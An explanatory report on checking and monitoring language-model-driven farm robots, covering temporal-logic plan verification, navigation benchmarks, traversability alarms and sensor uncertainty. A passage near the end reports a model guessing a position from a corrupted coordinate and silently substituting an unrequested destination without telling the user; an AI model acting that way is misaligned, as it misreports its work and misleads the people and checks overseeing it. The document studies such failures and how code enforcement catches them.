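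Every check could work as designed and still pass this plan. The schema accepts 300 as a number. A formula for this request need only require planting, skipping and planting in that order, which the plan does. GPT-5 had to check whether the sample runs matched the request, and they did. All these checks compare the plan with the farmer's sentence, which contained the mistake. The field's dimensions were available to Claude, and apparently to GPT-5, but no step of the procedure required either model to compare them with the row.

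The choice of logic also limits which rules the system can express. It allows only co-safe formulas, which contain single statements and their negations, "and", "or", "next", "until" and "finally". "Always" is missing, and Claude can't build it from the other operators. In full temporal logic, G insideField means the same as ¬F ¬insideField (it is not the case that the robot is finally outside), but a co-safe formula may use "not" only directly in front of a single statement. Zuzuárregui and Carpin accept this restriction because the judge has to work with runs of finite length. A finite run can prove that the robot reached a tree, but not that it always stays in the field, because it might leave on the next step. Co-safe formulas therefore work well for instructions to get something done, but not for most safety rules, which are about things that must never happen.

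However, a mission ends, so a rule about the boundary doesn't need "always":

insideField U (insideField ∧ missionDone)

The formula requires the robot to stay inside the field until the mission is done. insideField appears twice because "until" requires its left side to hold only before the final step. Without the repetition, the robot could finish just outside the field. The formula is co-safe, so Claude could have written it, or the researchers could have added it to every mission.

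Even so, it would not have caught the bean row error by itself. SPIN needs a value for insideField at each step, and a model that only lists tasks in order doesn't contain the robot's position, so other software would have to calculate that value. A program can use the row's starting point, direction and length to work out where the row ends and whether that point lies inside the polygon on the map. If the row starts at one edge and runs parallel to the 285-foot side, it ends 15 feet outside the field. insideField then becomes false before missionDone becomes true, and SPIN reports a counterexample. In an L-shaped field, the program would have to test the whole line, since a straight drive between two points inside the field can cross land outside it.

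Once the geometry is available, a simple program can find this mistake without temporal logic. Temporal logic is more useful for rules that combine place and order, such as keeping the seeder raised until the robot is in the row. *Mission Planning for Multiple Autonomous Agents under Complex Road Conditions*, by Gu, Baranov and colleagues, similarly combines a path-planning algorithm, which produces safe routes for teams of vehicles, with model checking, which produces and verifies their mission plans.

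Zuzuárregui and Carpin also conclude that checking the order of actions isn't enough, and call for "meta-constraints" that could apply to every mission. This seems the most promising direction, because an engineer could write the boundary rule once and test it thoroughly, and no language model would have to translate it again for each request. The rule would still cover only the planned route, which a robot may leave to get around an obstacle, so the robot also needs a geofence that works while it is moving.

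### When models share a misreading

The bean row went wrong even though the models understood the sentence. When a sentence is ambiguous, Claude may also misread it the same way in both the plan and the formula, and SPIN will then find that the two agree. Suppose the copy of Claude that writes the plan and the copy that writes the formula each misread 10% of requests. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same request only 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, and the comparison catches none of them.

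Two copies of the same model are probably prone to the same mistakes, even when they are kept apart so that neither can copy the other's answer. GPT-4o misread the request for pictures of nearby trees with every setting the researchers tried, so a second copy would probably have written a formula with the same error.

GPT-5 is therefore the only model in the system with a different background, and it caught at least one error. The request "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" can mean one reading per tree, two readings per tree, or two readings taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the sample runs from Claude's formula for this request, and Claude then corrected the formula.

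But models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave graduate-level science questions with four possible answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of those. Based on how often each model picked each letter, roughly five matches (about 38%) would be expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger comparison across three datasets, found the same pattern. Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Better models should misread fewer requests, but the remaining misreadings may be harder for another model to catch.

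Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which give two models few wrong answers to choose from. A mission plan can go wrong in many more ways, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. But an ambiguous sentence usually has only two or three plausible readings, so both models could easily choose the same wrong one.

Ding also tested whether a model that keeps giving the same answer is likely to be right. GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times in each test. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Five identical plans for the same request are therefore weak evidence that Claude understood it.

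Allowing ten retries per mission also makes it more likely that a wrong formula will pass. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly accepts a bad formula 5% of the time, and Claude keeps producing bad formulas for a difficult request. Over ten independent judgements, the chance that at least one bad formula gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real error rate is unknown, and Claude may correct the formula on the second attempt, but it would be safer to stop after two or three rejections and ask the farmer.

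### The farmer as judge

Zuzuárregui and Carpin designed their system so that a person can take GPT-5's place, but all their reported experiments used GPT-5. A farmer would have one clear advantage over GPT-5 because he knows which trees he meant. The sample runs are also fairly easy to read, so someone who has never heard of temporal logic can see that "take temperature, low temperature, measure carbon dioxide" is what he wanted.

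There is some evidence that this kind of help works. Dantas and colleagues cite a user study with 12 participants in which model checking improved the quality of people's plans and their satisfaction. They also describe a tool that prompts the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, although errors of meaning persisted when requirements were new or ambiguous. Because people get tired, a farmer who might check two sample runs carefully is unlikely to do the same for 32, and one who has to confirm every mission may start approving them without looking.

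He might well have approved the bean row too. He had estimated the length of his field himself, so a sample run that included planting 300 feet of long beans would have looked right to him. He would have been more likely to notice the mistake on a map showing the row extending past the edge of the field.

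## Finding the way by camera across farmland

A farmer can review a mission plan on a map before the robot leaves, but can't review a vision-language model's steering in advance, because the model selects each action from the current camera image. Researchers call this kind of steering vision-and-language navigation. For each new image, the model selects one of four actions (forward, rotate left, rotate right or stop), until it selects stop.

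Most of the evidence from farmland comes from one group at China Agricultural University. The group built the A2A ("Agriculture to Agriculture") benchmark and the first method for it, AgriVLN, and has since published several additions to that method.

### Short walks, long instructions

A2A contains 1,560 episodes. For each one, Zhao and colleagues acted out a piece of farm work, wrote an instruction describing the route, and steered a robot dog along it while its camera recorded from 38 centimetres above the ground. They then labelled every moment of the video with the action the dog was taking. The routes average 7.1 metres. The episodes cover forest (384), farm (372), greenhouse (258), garden (258), mountain (198) and village (90).

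The instructions average 46 words, because they imitate the way people talk. In one, the speaker greets the dog, tells it to rotate right towards some sunflowers, and then changes the direction to left. GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, often lost its place in such instructions. Before the robot starts, AgriVLN therefore has the model split the instruction into subtasks, each with a start condition and an end condition. The model then works on one subtask at a time and marks it as done before going on to the next.

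The list raised success from 33% to 47%. (The paper's abstract gives 31% and 42%, apparently from an earlier version.) With two-step instructions, success rose only from 51% to 58%, but with three steps it rose from 15% to 38%, and with four or more from 0% to 14%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worse with the list, succeeding in 33% of episodes rather than 38%.

In *T-araVLN* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), rewriting the instruction helped more than any other change tested. The larger GPT-4.1 removed chatter, corrected slips of the tongue and spelled out when to stop. This took between 0.8 and 2.5 seconds per instruction and raised success to 63%. Under one rule, the robot continues until the target fills the camera's view, rather than until it "reaches" the target. That rule alone brought success to 57%, evidently because GPT-4.1 mini had been stopping the robot too early.

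The rule suits a target the size of a tractor, but a spray bottle fills the view only when the camera almost touches it. In one of the paper's examples, the target is a woman the robot has to approach.

### What counts as success

An episode is a success if the robot stops within 2 metres of the target. This threshold is generous on a 7-metre route and too loose for some farm work, since few sensors can measure a leaf from 2 metres away. The success rate also does not reflect how the robot got there, so trampled seedlings or a near miss with a farm worker do not lower it.

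A second measure, navigation error, is the distance left between the stopping point and the target. A robot that hits its target can get a perfect navigation error, while the success rate counts the episode as a failure. In this respect navigation error is the worse safety measure, although it looks more like one. In an example from *TEA-AgriVLN*, the model chose to move forward when the robot had already reached some flowerpots. The researchers score this as a collision, which means a failed episode with a navigation error of 0.00 metres. A crude baseline labelled "Fixed" also has an error of 0.00 metres on two-step instructions, better than the 0.32 metres for people, although it never succeeds.

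This oddity makes it possible to estimate how often the robot hit something. Without the subtask list, GPT-4.1 mini failed 49% of two-step instructions, yet its average error was only 0.60 metres. If every failure except a collision ended more than 2 metres from the target, at most 30% of attempts could have ended that way (0.30 × 2 = 0.60), and the remaining failures, at least 19% of attempts, must have been collisions.

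With the list, the average error on the same instructions rose to 2.32 metres. Zhao and colleagues explain that AgriVLN tends to stop too early, whereas a competing method gets closer and reaches the target more often. On a farm, stopping too early would usually be safer, even though it produces a larger error.

### Replaying the right route

The model never drives the robot in these tests, so the next picture always comes from the recording. If the model picks left where the dog went right, the next picture still shows the view after the right turn. The episode fails only once the model's choices have differed from the recorded actions for four seconds. *SUM-AgriVLN* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a walk in which the dog covered about 3.5 metres in 2.8 seconds. At that pace, a robot that went forward by mistake for four seconds would travel 5 metres. In the replay, a model that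 returned to the right action after three seconds would receive no penalty.

Replay makes the test easier because errors can't build up. A real robot that turns slightly too far gets a slightly wrong picture and has to choose its next action from that. It may also enter the wrong row and need to get out again, which never happens in the recordings because a person always kept the dog on the best route. But replay also makes the test harder, because a different and equally safe route to the target counts as a failure. The 47% therefore measures agreement with a human driver, and it could be well above or below the rate at which a real robot would reach its target. *T-araVLN* lists trials on the robot dog as future work.

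*SUM-AgriVLN* probably benefits from replay more than the other methods. It builds a three-dimensional image of the scene from an earlier run and shows it to the model on the next run, which raised success from 47% to 54%. In the main example, the robot without the memory gets the same instruction twice and stops exactly 5.27 metres short both times. The second run therefore seems to use the same video as the first, so the memory matches the view perfectly. On a real second visit, the light would have changed and somebody might have parked a trailer on the path.

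### Asking whether the ground is passable

*TEA-AgriVLN* comes closest to a safety check in this series. It estimates traversability, meaning whether a given robot can safely cross a given patch of ground. Indoors, this is usually obvious from telling floor from wall, but in a field it depends on the machine, since a robot dog may get through young maize that a person can't.

The check runs whenever the model chooses forward or stop. First, a model called SAM 2.1 divides the picture into segments, and the check discards any smaller than 2% of the picture. A vision-language model then receives the remaining segments and the information that the robot is a four-legged dog, and sorts the segments into those the robot can cross and those it can't.

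The next step looks only at the zone Z directly ahead of the robot, a trapezium that covers about 3.6% of the picture. Software calculates how much of it each group fills:

S₊ = |crossable segments ∩ Z| / |Z|

S₋ = |blocked segments ∩ Z| / |Z|

The vertical bars stand for a number of pixels. Fixed rules then decide whether to raise an alarm:

| Model's choice | Alarm if |
|---|---|
| Forward | S₋ > 0.1 |
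| Stop | S₊ > 0.5 and S₋ < 0.1 |

Suppose the model chooses forward and a crate fills 30% of the zone. S₋ is 0.3, so the alarm goes off. The model then gets the same question along with a coloured map of crossable and blocked ground, and its new answer replaces the old one.

With these thresholds, the robot could miss a low obstacle. Pictures in these tests measure 640 by 360 pixels, so the zone contains about 8,300 pixels, and the filter discards segments of up to 4,600. A low object, such as a stone or a coiled hose, could therefore fill half the zone and still be discarded before the software calculates S₋. The forward rule checks only for ground that the model has marked as blocked, so unlabelled ground does not stop the robot. It would be safer to let the robot move forward only when S₊ is high, although it would then make more unnecessary stops.

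### What the alarm achieved

The overall gain, from 47% to 54%, depended heavily on the ground:

| Ground | Without alarm | With alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Paved road | 43% | 56% |
| Meadow | 40% | 47% |
| Dirt | 57% | 60% |
| Sparse plants | 55% | 55% |

The alarm helped most on paved roads, where ground is easiest to tell from obstacles. It made no difference to success among sparse plants, which include young maize and are probably the most farm-like of the four categories. The researchers explain that such ground is too visually cluttered for the segmentation. In one case, the segmenter did not separate a tree trunk from the fallen leaves around it, so the map left out the tree and the model continued forward.

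It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the traversability estimate. When the researchers replaced the segments with the zone itself, success fell only from 54% to 52%. Part of the gain might come from giving the model a second chance to answer, which they did not test without a map.

The second answer also comes from the same model as the first. GPT-4.1 mini made the navigation decisions and, as far as the reported settings show, also sorted the segments. If it mistakes a muddy ditch for a path, that mistake can affect its first choice, the map and its second choice. Unlike a stop enforced by separate equipment, even a correct alarm can't hold the robot back. It only prompts the model to reconsider, and the model can answer "forward" again.

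The alarm can also make the robot less cautious. In one meadow episode, the model chose to stop because the robot seemed about to enter a river. The strip ahead was grass, so the alarm went off, and the model concluded that some ground remained before the water and went on. This was correct in the recording, since the robot had not yet reached the bank. But a rule that makes the model reconsider a stop beside a river needs a very reliable estimate of the ground, and the estimate is least reliable among plants. A more cautious version would sound the alarm only for forward moves. It would lose some of the gain in success, because stopping too early is one of AgriVLN's main weaknesses.

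Traversability covers only what the robot can cross. A robot dog that can get through young maize may still flatten it, and the prompt contains no question about crop damage.

### When the farmer says the wrong word

Most tests use correct instructions. In *IMAC-AgriVLN*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made three faulty versions of each A2A instruction, one with a wrong adjective, one with a wrong noun and one with a wrong verb, for 4,680 in total. Each version contains one mistake, usually a single changed word. A language model generated possible mistakes, and a person chose the most plausible ones.

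One wrong word cut AgriVLN's success rate from 23% to 10%. It started from 23% instead of 47% because it ran on smaller models here. Random choices scored 6% in this study and 9% in the group's other papers, so the model lost most of its advantage over chance. People's success rate fell from 87% to 77%, and was lowest, at 71%, when the wrong word was a verb, such as "revolve" in place of "go".

In one episode, the researchers changed "signboard" to "billboard" in the instruction. AgriVLN kept the robot moving because a billboard should have looked bigger, and the robot crashed into a fence. The researchers' remedy, IMAC, uses a vision-language model to check whether the instruction fits the picture, at the start and at every step, and to replace words that seem wrong. Here it changed "billboard" to "sign", and the robot stopped in time.

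IMAC raised success on mistaken instructions from 10% to 14%. It identified 57% of the wrong nouns but only 15% of the wrong verbs and 9% of the wrong adjectives. With correct instructions, success fell from 23% to 21%, because IMAC sometimes changed words that were right. In one episode, the robot had to turn towards a person standing outside the camera's view. The camera showed a cornfield and no person, so IMAC changed "person" to "cornfield". The robot was already facing the cornfield, so it stopped early.

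With these figures, IMAC raises the success rate by 4 percentage points when an instruction contains a mistake, but lowers it by 2 when the instruction is correct. It therefore improves the overall success rate only if more than a third of instructions contain a mistake, which seems unlikely. This threshold is approximate because the figures are rounded.

A version that asked the farmer before changing anything might keep most of the benefit and reduce the drawbacks. Asking is feasible at the start of a trip, while the farmer is still nearby.

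### Smaller models on board

A robot in an orchard without a network has to run its model on board. AgriVLN scored 47% with GPT-4.1 mini, which runs in a data centre, and 23% with two models on the researchers' own computer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the actions, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 handled the language work. Both were compressed, with most of their numbers stored in about four bits each, to fit on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

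| Scene | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini with alarm | Local models | Local models with depth estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 66% | 71% | 47% | 60% |
| Greenhouse | 35% | 49% | 12% | 19% |
| Forest | 33% | 38% | 6% | 13% |
| Mountain | 50% | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| Garden | 49% | 56% | 23% | 30% |
| Village | 47% | 80% | 27% | 33% |
| All | 47% | 54% | 23% | 32% |

The difference between 47% and 23% cannot safely be attributed to working offline, because the local set-up also used different models from different companies for both jobs. The researchers did not run the uncompressed versions for comparison, so compression may have lowered the result a lot or hardly at all. Picture size is a less likely cause, because GPT-4.1 mini did better than 47% in *TEA-AgriVLN* and *T-araVLN* with pictures of 640 by 360 pixels, the same size the local models received.

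Another cloud model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored only 24% with the same method, so the choice of model matters at least as much as where it runs. All these models are more than a year old, and current small models may have closed part of the gap.

The last column comes from *MDE-AgriVLN* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which added a model that estimates a grid of distances in metres from a single picture. With this model, success rose from 23% to 32%. The extra step takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds per decision, which is slow for a moving robot.

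The distances also caused a new kind of error. One instruction told the robot to approach a suspicious person and stop very close to her. The nearest point in the picture was a maize plant 0.44 metres away in the top left corner. The vision-language model mistook this for the distance to the person, so the robot stopped too early. Stopping early was harmless here, but if the model assigned a large distance to someone nearby, the robot would keep moving towards her.

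The local models perform poorly even in the easier scenes. On farms, where they do best, they fail four times in ten when using the depth estimates. The published results are broken down by scene, ground and instruction length, with no separate results for dust or rain, which would make the pictures harder to read.

### Checking a model's judgement against the ground

*PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's assessment of the ground with what happened when a robot drove over it, which *TEA-AgriVLN* does not do. The robot was a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled research vehicle, driven on asphalt, snow, vegetation and woodland. It had no camera input, so GPT-5 judged the ground from lidar, using a picture made from the strength of the reflected laser light and three views of the surrounding shapes.

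GPT-5 gave each patch of ground three scores between 0 and 1, for how much power the robot would need, how much it would shake and how much its wheels would slip. The robot then measured all three. It calculated power from battery voltage and current, vibration from its acceleration, and wheel slip from the difference between the speed the software commanded and the speed the robot reached.

The researchers report the match as R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a straight line through GPT-5's scores accounts for. It was 0.74 for power, 0.67 for vibration and 0.57 for slip. The three scores then form a single difficulty score, in which a better match earns a larger weight:

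difficulty = 0.37 × power + 0.34 × vibration + 0.29 × slip

The weights are so close to one third each that a plain average would give nearly the same result. GPT-5's ratings clearly reflect some real property of the ground, but they match slip least well, and slip may matter most for getting stuck. The measurements also come only from ground the robot crossed, so they can't show how GPT-5 would rate a bog or ditch that would have trapped the robot.

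In the field, the robot used GPT-5 only as a fallback. An ordinary planner looked for a route based on the shapes the lidar detected. If it found none, GPT-5 assessed the obstructed area, and the planner tried again with the new scores. If that failed too, a person took over. The robot drove a 1,277-metre circuit five times on three days, with these results:

| Section | Length | Driven autonomously, planner only | Driven autonomously, with GPT-5 | Interventions, planner only | Interventions, with GPT-5 |
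|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 319 m | 85.2% | 96.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Grass | 221 m | 12.3% | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Woods | 356 m | 22.7% | 92.6% | 5 | 2 |
| Car park | 381 m | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole circuit | 1,277 m | 59.6% | 97.0% | 11 | 3 |

Tall grass is the clearest reason to use a language model here, because a planner that considers only shapes treats it as a wall. A farm robot would face the same problem wherever weeds or crops hang over the track. However, the average circuit took 65.3 minutes instead of 45.2, mainly because of the queries to GPT-5 and the extra planning. The robot also needed a connection to OpenAI's servers.

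Jiao and colleagues present the 11 interventions with the planner alone and the 3 with GPT-5 as totals for all 6.4 kilometres. But they also give an average of 412.9 metres between interventions with GPT-5, which is correct only if the robot needed three interventions on each circuit, or about 15 in all. The improvement over the planner alone is the same either way, but if the average is correct, a person had to step in about five times as often as the abstract suggests.

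All three remaining interventions were necessary. A closed gate, a fallen branch and a mannequin blocked the way, and the robot asked for help each time instead of driving on. If it met all three on every circuit, it stopped correctly 15 times. Even 15 independent successes would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%, and these were not independent because the robot kept meeting the same three objects.

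PIVOT is stronger evidence than the A2A results in one important way, because the robot had to continue from wherever its own mistakes left it. However, it was not tested on a farm, and GPT-5 did not have to follow a spoken instruction.

The fallback design also limits what GPT-5 can contribute to safety. The robot consults it only after the ordinary planner has failed to find a route, so GPT-5 can allow ground that the planner had ruled out but can't veto a route that the planner has found. For example, deep mud is often flat, so a planner that relies on the shape of the ground may send the robot straight across it without consulting GPT-5, which might have predicted the wheel slip.

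## Noisy sensors and uncertain decisions

A farm robot with a good plan and a good steering model can still end up in a ditch because its position estimate is off by a metre. Every measurement has an error, and conventional robot software tracks the likely size of that error. A language model usually receives only the measurement, as a number or a word.

### How far off the position can be

Satellite positioning with RTK correction is very accurate under an open sky. In *Wi-Fi and Satellite-Based Location Techniques for Intelligent Agricultural Machinery* (2014), an autonomous tractor in these conditions had a horizontal accuracy of 2.5 cm and never strayed more than 4 cm sideways from its line.

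Trees make positioning much worse. The trackers in *Validation of Real-Time Kinematic (RTK) Devices on Sheep* (2021) had errors below 10 cm in the open, but around 1 metre when researchers carried them among trees or blocked the signal with their bodies. In *ForVis* (2026), a drone under forest canopy got a full RTK position only intermittently. Tomaštík and Everett got median errors below 10 cm under trees with a cheap receiver in *Static Positioning under Tree Canopy Using Low-Cost GNSS Receivers* (2023), but they kept the receiver still for 20 minutes at a time and processed the data afterwards, so their method wouldn't help a moving robot.

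An orchard robot can therefore go from good to bad reception within a few metres. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026), a study of an outdoor robot, gives the receiver's own estimates of its error:

| Receiver status | Satellites used (average) | Estimated horizontal error |
|---|---|---|
| Full RTK correction | 26 | 1.4 cm |
| Partial RTK correction | 25 | 9 cm |
| No RTK correction | 21 | 1.5 m |
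| Bad fix | 3 | 14 m |

The error grows a hundredfold between the first and third rows, although the receiver loses only five satellites. *Terrain Modeling and Cost Map Construction for Autonomous Agricultural Vehicles* (2026), a review of work in hilly orchards, likewise warns against judging reception by the number of visible satellites alone.

In the runs with the worst reception, the robot had no RTK correction for 13.6% of the time and a bad fix for another 0.8%, with errors of up to 33 metres. These short spells raised the mean error to 68 cm, while the median stayed at 1.4 cm. A manufacturer could accurately advertise the median without telling buyers that errors can reach 33 metres.

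When the satellite signal drops out, many robots estimate how far they have travelled by counting wheel turns. If the wheels lose a tenth of each turn to slip, the robot has moved 9 metres when its software estimates 10. This error grows with distance.

### Dust, rain and glare

A lidar's laser reflects off dust particles, so a dust cloud can look like a solid object and make the robot stop unnecessarily. Dust can also hide an obstacle behind it, as the review *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) points out.

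*Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports that on building sites, dense dust near a lidar sensor can return the strongest echo and dominate the lidar's picture. Dust usually reflects weakly, however, while cones and a mannequin behind the cloud still gave strong reflections, so software can partly solve the problem by deleting weak reflections. This filter can also delete ground obscured by the dust, which reflected weakly too, and it might delete an animal with a dark, wet coat.

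Dirt on a lidar sensor may be worse than dust in the air. In *AVD* (2026), a study of a remote-controlled wheelchair, the lidar kept 96% of its valid readings in water mist and 93% in fine dust, compared with clear conditions, but only 77% with a thin film over its window. The test objects stood within about a metre, so the laser crossed very little mist or dust, which would presumably cause a greater loss at 20 metres. The film would cause about the same loss at any distance, and it stays on the window after the dust has settled.

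Cameras have similar limits. For *RB-Dust* (2023), researchers photographed dust from a tractor cab while a disc harrow worked the soil. Software removed thin dust from the images very well but reached its limits when the dust was dense. Vibration also blurs images, and *AgriSense* measured the effect of blur on three image classifiers trained to recognise crop diseases. All three were about 99% accurate on sharp images, but their accuracy fell to 86%, 59% and 37% on blurred ones. Their accuracy on sharp images therefore didn't indicate which one would remain accurate on blurred images.

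### What a bare number leaves out

The Kalman filter that estimates a robot's position also estimates how uncertain that position is. The software that writes the language model's prompt often leaves this uncertainty out, so the prompt contains only something like "distance to boundary: 0.5 m".

Suppose the position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that the robot is already across a boundary that seems to be a distance *d* away is

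P(across) = 1 − Φ(d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. For a distance of 0.5 metres:

| Standard deviation | d / σ | Chance of being across |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 25 | practically zero |
| 9 cm | 5.6 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 30 cm | 1.7 | about 5% |
| 1.5 m | 0.33 | about 37% |

The model receives the same sentence in all four cases. Adding "± 0.3 m" would help, but the model would still have to do the statistics. It is safer for ordinary software to turn the uncertainty into a margin. With a standard deviation of 30 cm, the robot has to stay about 1.1 metres from the boundary to keep the chance that it is over the line below 1 in 10,000.

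The tiny chances in the first two rows hold only while reception stays good. Suppose the receiver has a bad fix 0.8% of the time, with an error of about 14 metres. Then a robot that seems to be half a metre inside the field is almost as likely to be outside it as inside. These bad fixes alone make the overall chance of being outside about 0.4%, or 1 in 250, however accurate the other fixes are. The receiver reports its status, so software can stop the robot when the correction disappears, provided someone has programmed it to check that status.

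Labels such as "dry", "clear" or "healthy" discard even more. In the Merced researchers' example, the robot's next task depends on whether the temperature is below 30°C. If the true temperature is 30.5°C and the thermometer's random error has a standard deviation of 1°C, the reading will fall below 30°C and trigger the wrong task 31% of the time. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation and reduces the error rate to 16%.

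Averaging does not correct drift, the slow shift that soil and gas sensors develop as they age or get dirty. If a carbon dioxide sensor reads 50 parts per million too high, the average of a hundred readings will be precise but still 50 too high. Only a comparison with a reference instrument reveals the error. If a language model's prompt contains only the reading, the model has no information about when that comparison was last made, even if it was two years ago.

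### How sure is sure enough

The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how certain a robot must be before it drives on. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 times as much as a needless stop, and let *p* be the chance that something is in the way. Driving on costs 10,000 × p on average, and stopping costs 1 × (1 − p), because the stop is wasted only if the path was clear. The robot should drive on only if

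10,000 × p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/10,001

or about 1 in 10,000. A detector that is 99% sure the path is clear is therefore not nearly sure enough, because the remaining 1% is a hundred times too high. If the detector passes on only the word "clear", the software that receives it cannot distinguish 99% from 99.999%.

The ratio of 10,000 is an assumption, and it is probably too low for people. Deere's remote staff need about 23 seconds to restart a tractor after a false alarm, so 10,000 false alarms would waste about 64 hours of tractor time. Injuring someone is surely worse than that. For a plastic crate, a ratio of 100 might be reasonable, and the robot could then accept a risk of about 1%. Whether the robot should stop therefore depends on what the obstacle might be as well as how likely it is to be there.

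Demonstrating such a low miss rate is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials with no misses. Studies of language models on robots typically include between 20 and a few hundred trials.

### Five looks through the same dust

An obvious remedy is to check for obstacles more than once. If a camera misses an obstacle 10% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which would easily meet the threshold.

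Suppose a robot looks for an obstacle five times, and each look has a 1 in 10 chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five looks miss is 1 in 100,000. If one dust cloud obscures all five looks, they help little more than a single look, and the chance of missing the obstacle stays close to 1 in 10. Even a small shared cause removes most of the benefit. If one in ten misses comes from dust that obscures every look and the rest are independent, the dust alone causes the robot to miss the obstacle in 1% of cases, a thousand times the rate for independent looks.

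More pictures from the same spot therefore add little. The robot gains more from waiting until the dust settles, moving to another viewpoint, or using a sensor that fails for different reasons. Dust can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time, since both need light to get through it. The lidar review mentions that radar copes better with bad weather.

### A guessed coordinate

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model does when a sensor delivers no usable value. In their simulated rescue mission, a drone searches for a victim and publishes the victim's position, and a rover then drives there. A farm could use the same arrangement to send a ground robot to a sick tree. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini planned the mission from text and never saw the drone's camera images.

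The researchers compared four versions of the system. In the simplest, the model had no list of what the robots could do. The second added that list and the limits of the permitted area. The third also put the mission rules in the prompt, such as a requirement that the drone find the victim before the rover leaves. The fourth used the same prompt as the third, but a conventional program checked every step immediately before sending it to a robot. If the program rejected the whole plan at the start, the model had one chance to write a new one.

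Each version ran 20 scenarios, 12 ordinary and 8 with a fault. In four of the faulty scenarios, a robot was unavailable, and in two, the destination was outside the permitted area. In the seventh, the drone found the victim, but the coordinate arrived corrupted, as a code meaning "not a number". In the eighth, the drone finished its search without detecting the victim.

| Version | Steps that matched a real skill and valid details | Steps wrongly sent to a robot | Faults blocked |
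|---|---|---|---|
| No skill list | 51% | 53% | 0 of 8 |
| Skill list | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| Skill list and rules in the prompt | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| Same prompt, rules enforced in code | 96% | 0% | 8 of 8 |

The model planned much better when it was told what the robots could do, but telling it the rules did not stop any of the faults. When the coordinate was corrupt, the model without enforcement guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. A guess is more dangerous than an error message because it looks like any other coordinate. The checking program avoids this problem by reading the drone's published position directly instead of relying on the model's version. If it finds no valid number, it refuses to send the rover.

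Without enforcement, all eight faulty steps were sent, and six of them moved a robot. One rover with a destination outside the permitted area kept driving until the mission's 300-second limit. The other two steps moved nothing because the navigation software rejected their malformed destinations. These two were probably the corrupt coordinate and the missed victim, since the four unavailable robots and two forbidden destinations account for the six steps that moved a robot. If so, the guess never moved the rover in these runs, though a better-formatted guess might have.

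Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with software stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. This time they sent identical plans through both versions, so that only the enforcement differed. The version without enforcement wrongly sent out 9 of 35 steps, and the version with it wrongly sent out none. One request was to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad" that did not exist. A model without a list of places invented a skill, which is easy to detect. With the full list, the model replaced the helipad with a real place nobody had asked for, without reporting the change. The program caught this because one of its rules forbids changing a destination the user has named.

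The evidence comes from one model and few faults. Even 8 out of 8 is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 68%, and the researchers chose faults that their rules covered. A coordinate that is wrong by 1.5 metres is still a valid number inside the permitted area, so the program would accept it. Enforcement in code handles missing and impossible data well, but it can catch noisy data only if it checks the size of the error.

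### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Noisy data would be less dangerous if a model's confidence fell when its answers got worse. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three older models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) about pictures with increasing noise, blur or compression. On 36 easy questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of damage. GPT-4 Vision correctly spotted a tag on a sheep's ear in one picture, but found nothing unusual about the sheep after some noise was added. It reported 95% confidence in both answers.

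Models small enough to run on a robot have the same problem. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models with about two billion parameters on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and then degraded the photographs in software. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL was 99% accurate on the originals and 87% accurate under the strongest glare. When the brightness fell to 15% and noise increased, its accuracy dropped to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

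A better signal is the probability that a language model assigns to each piece of text it produces, which developers can read if the model is open. In most conditions, when one of Qwen2-VL's right answers was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability more than 90% of the time. The figure for undamaged pictures rests on a single wrong answer, but conditions with more mistakes gave similar results. In severe low light, the figure fell to 62%, which is not clearly better than chance. Ferdous therefore recommends checking the quality of a picture before giving it to the model. On a robot, a few lines of code could measure brightness and reject pictures that are too dark.

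These tests used food photographs and artificial darkness, so the results may not hold in an orchard. A robot also needs a reliable measure of the model's confidence about individual objects in its path. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes this as an unsolved problem, although training on partly altered images brought the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy.

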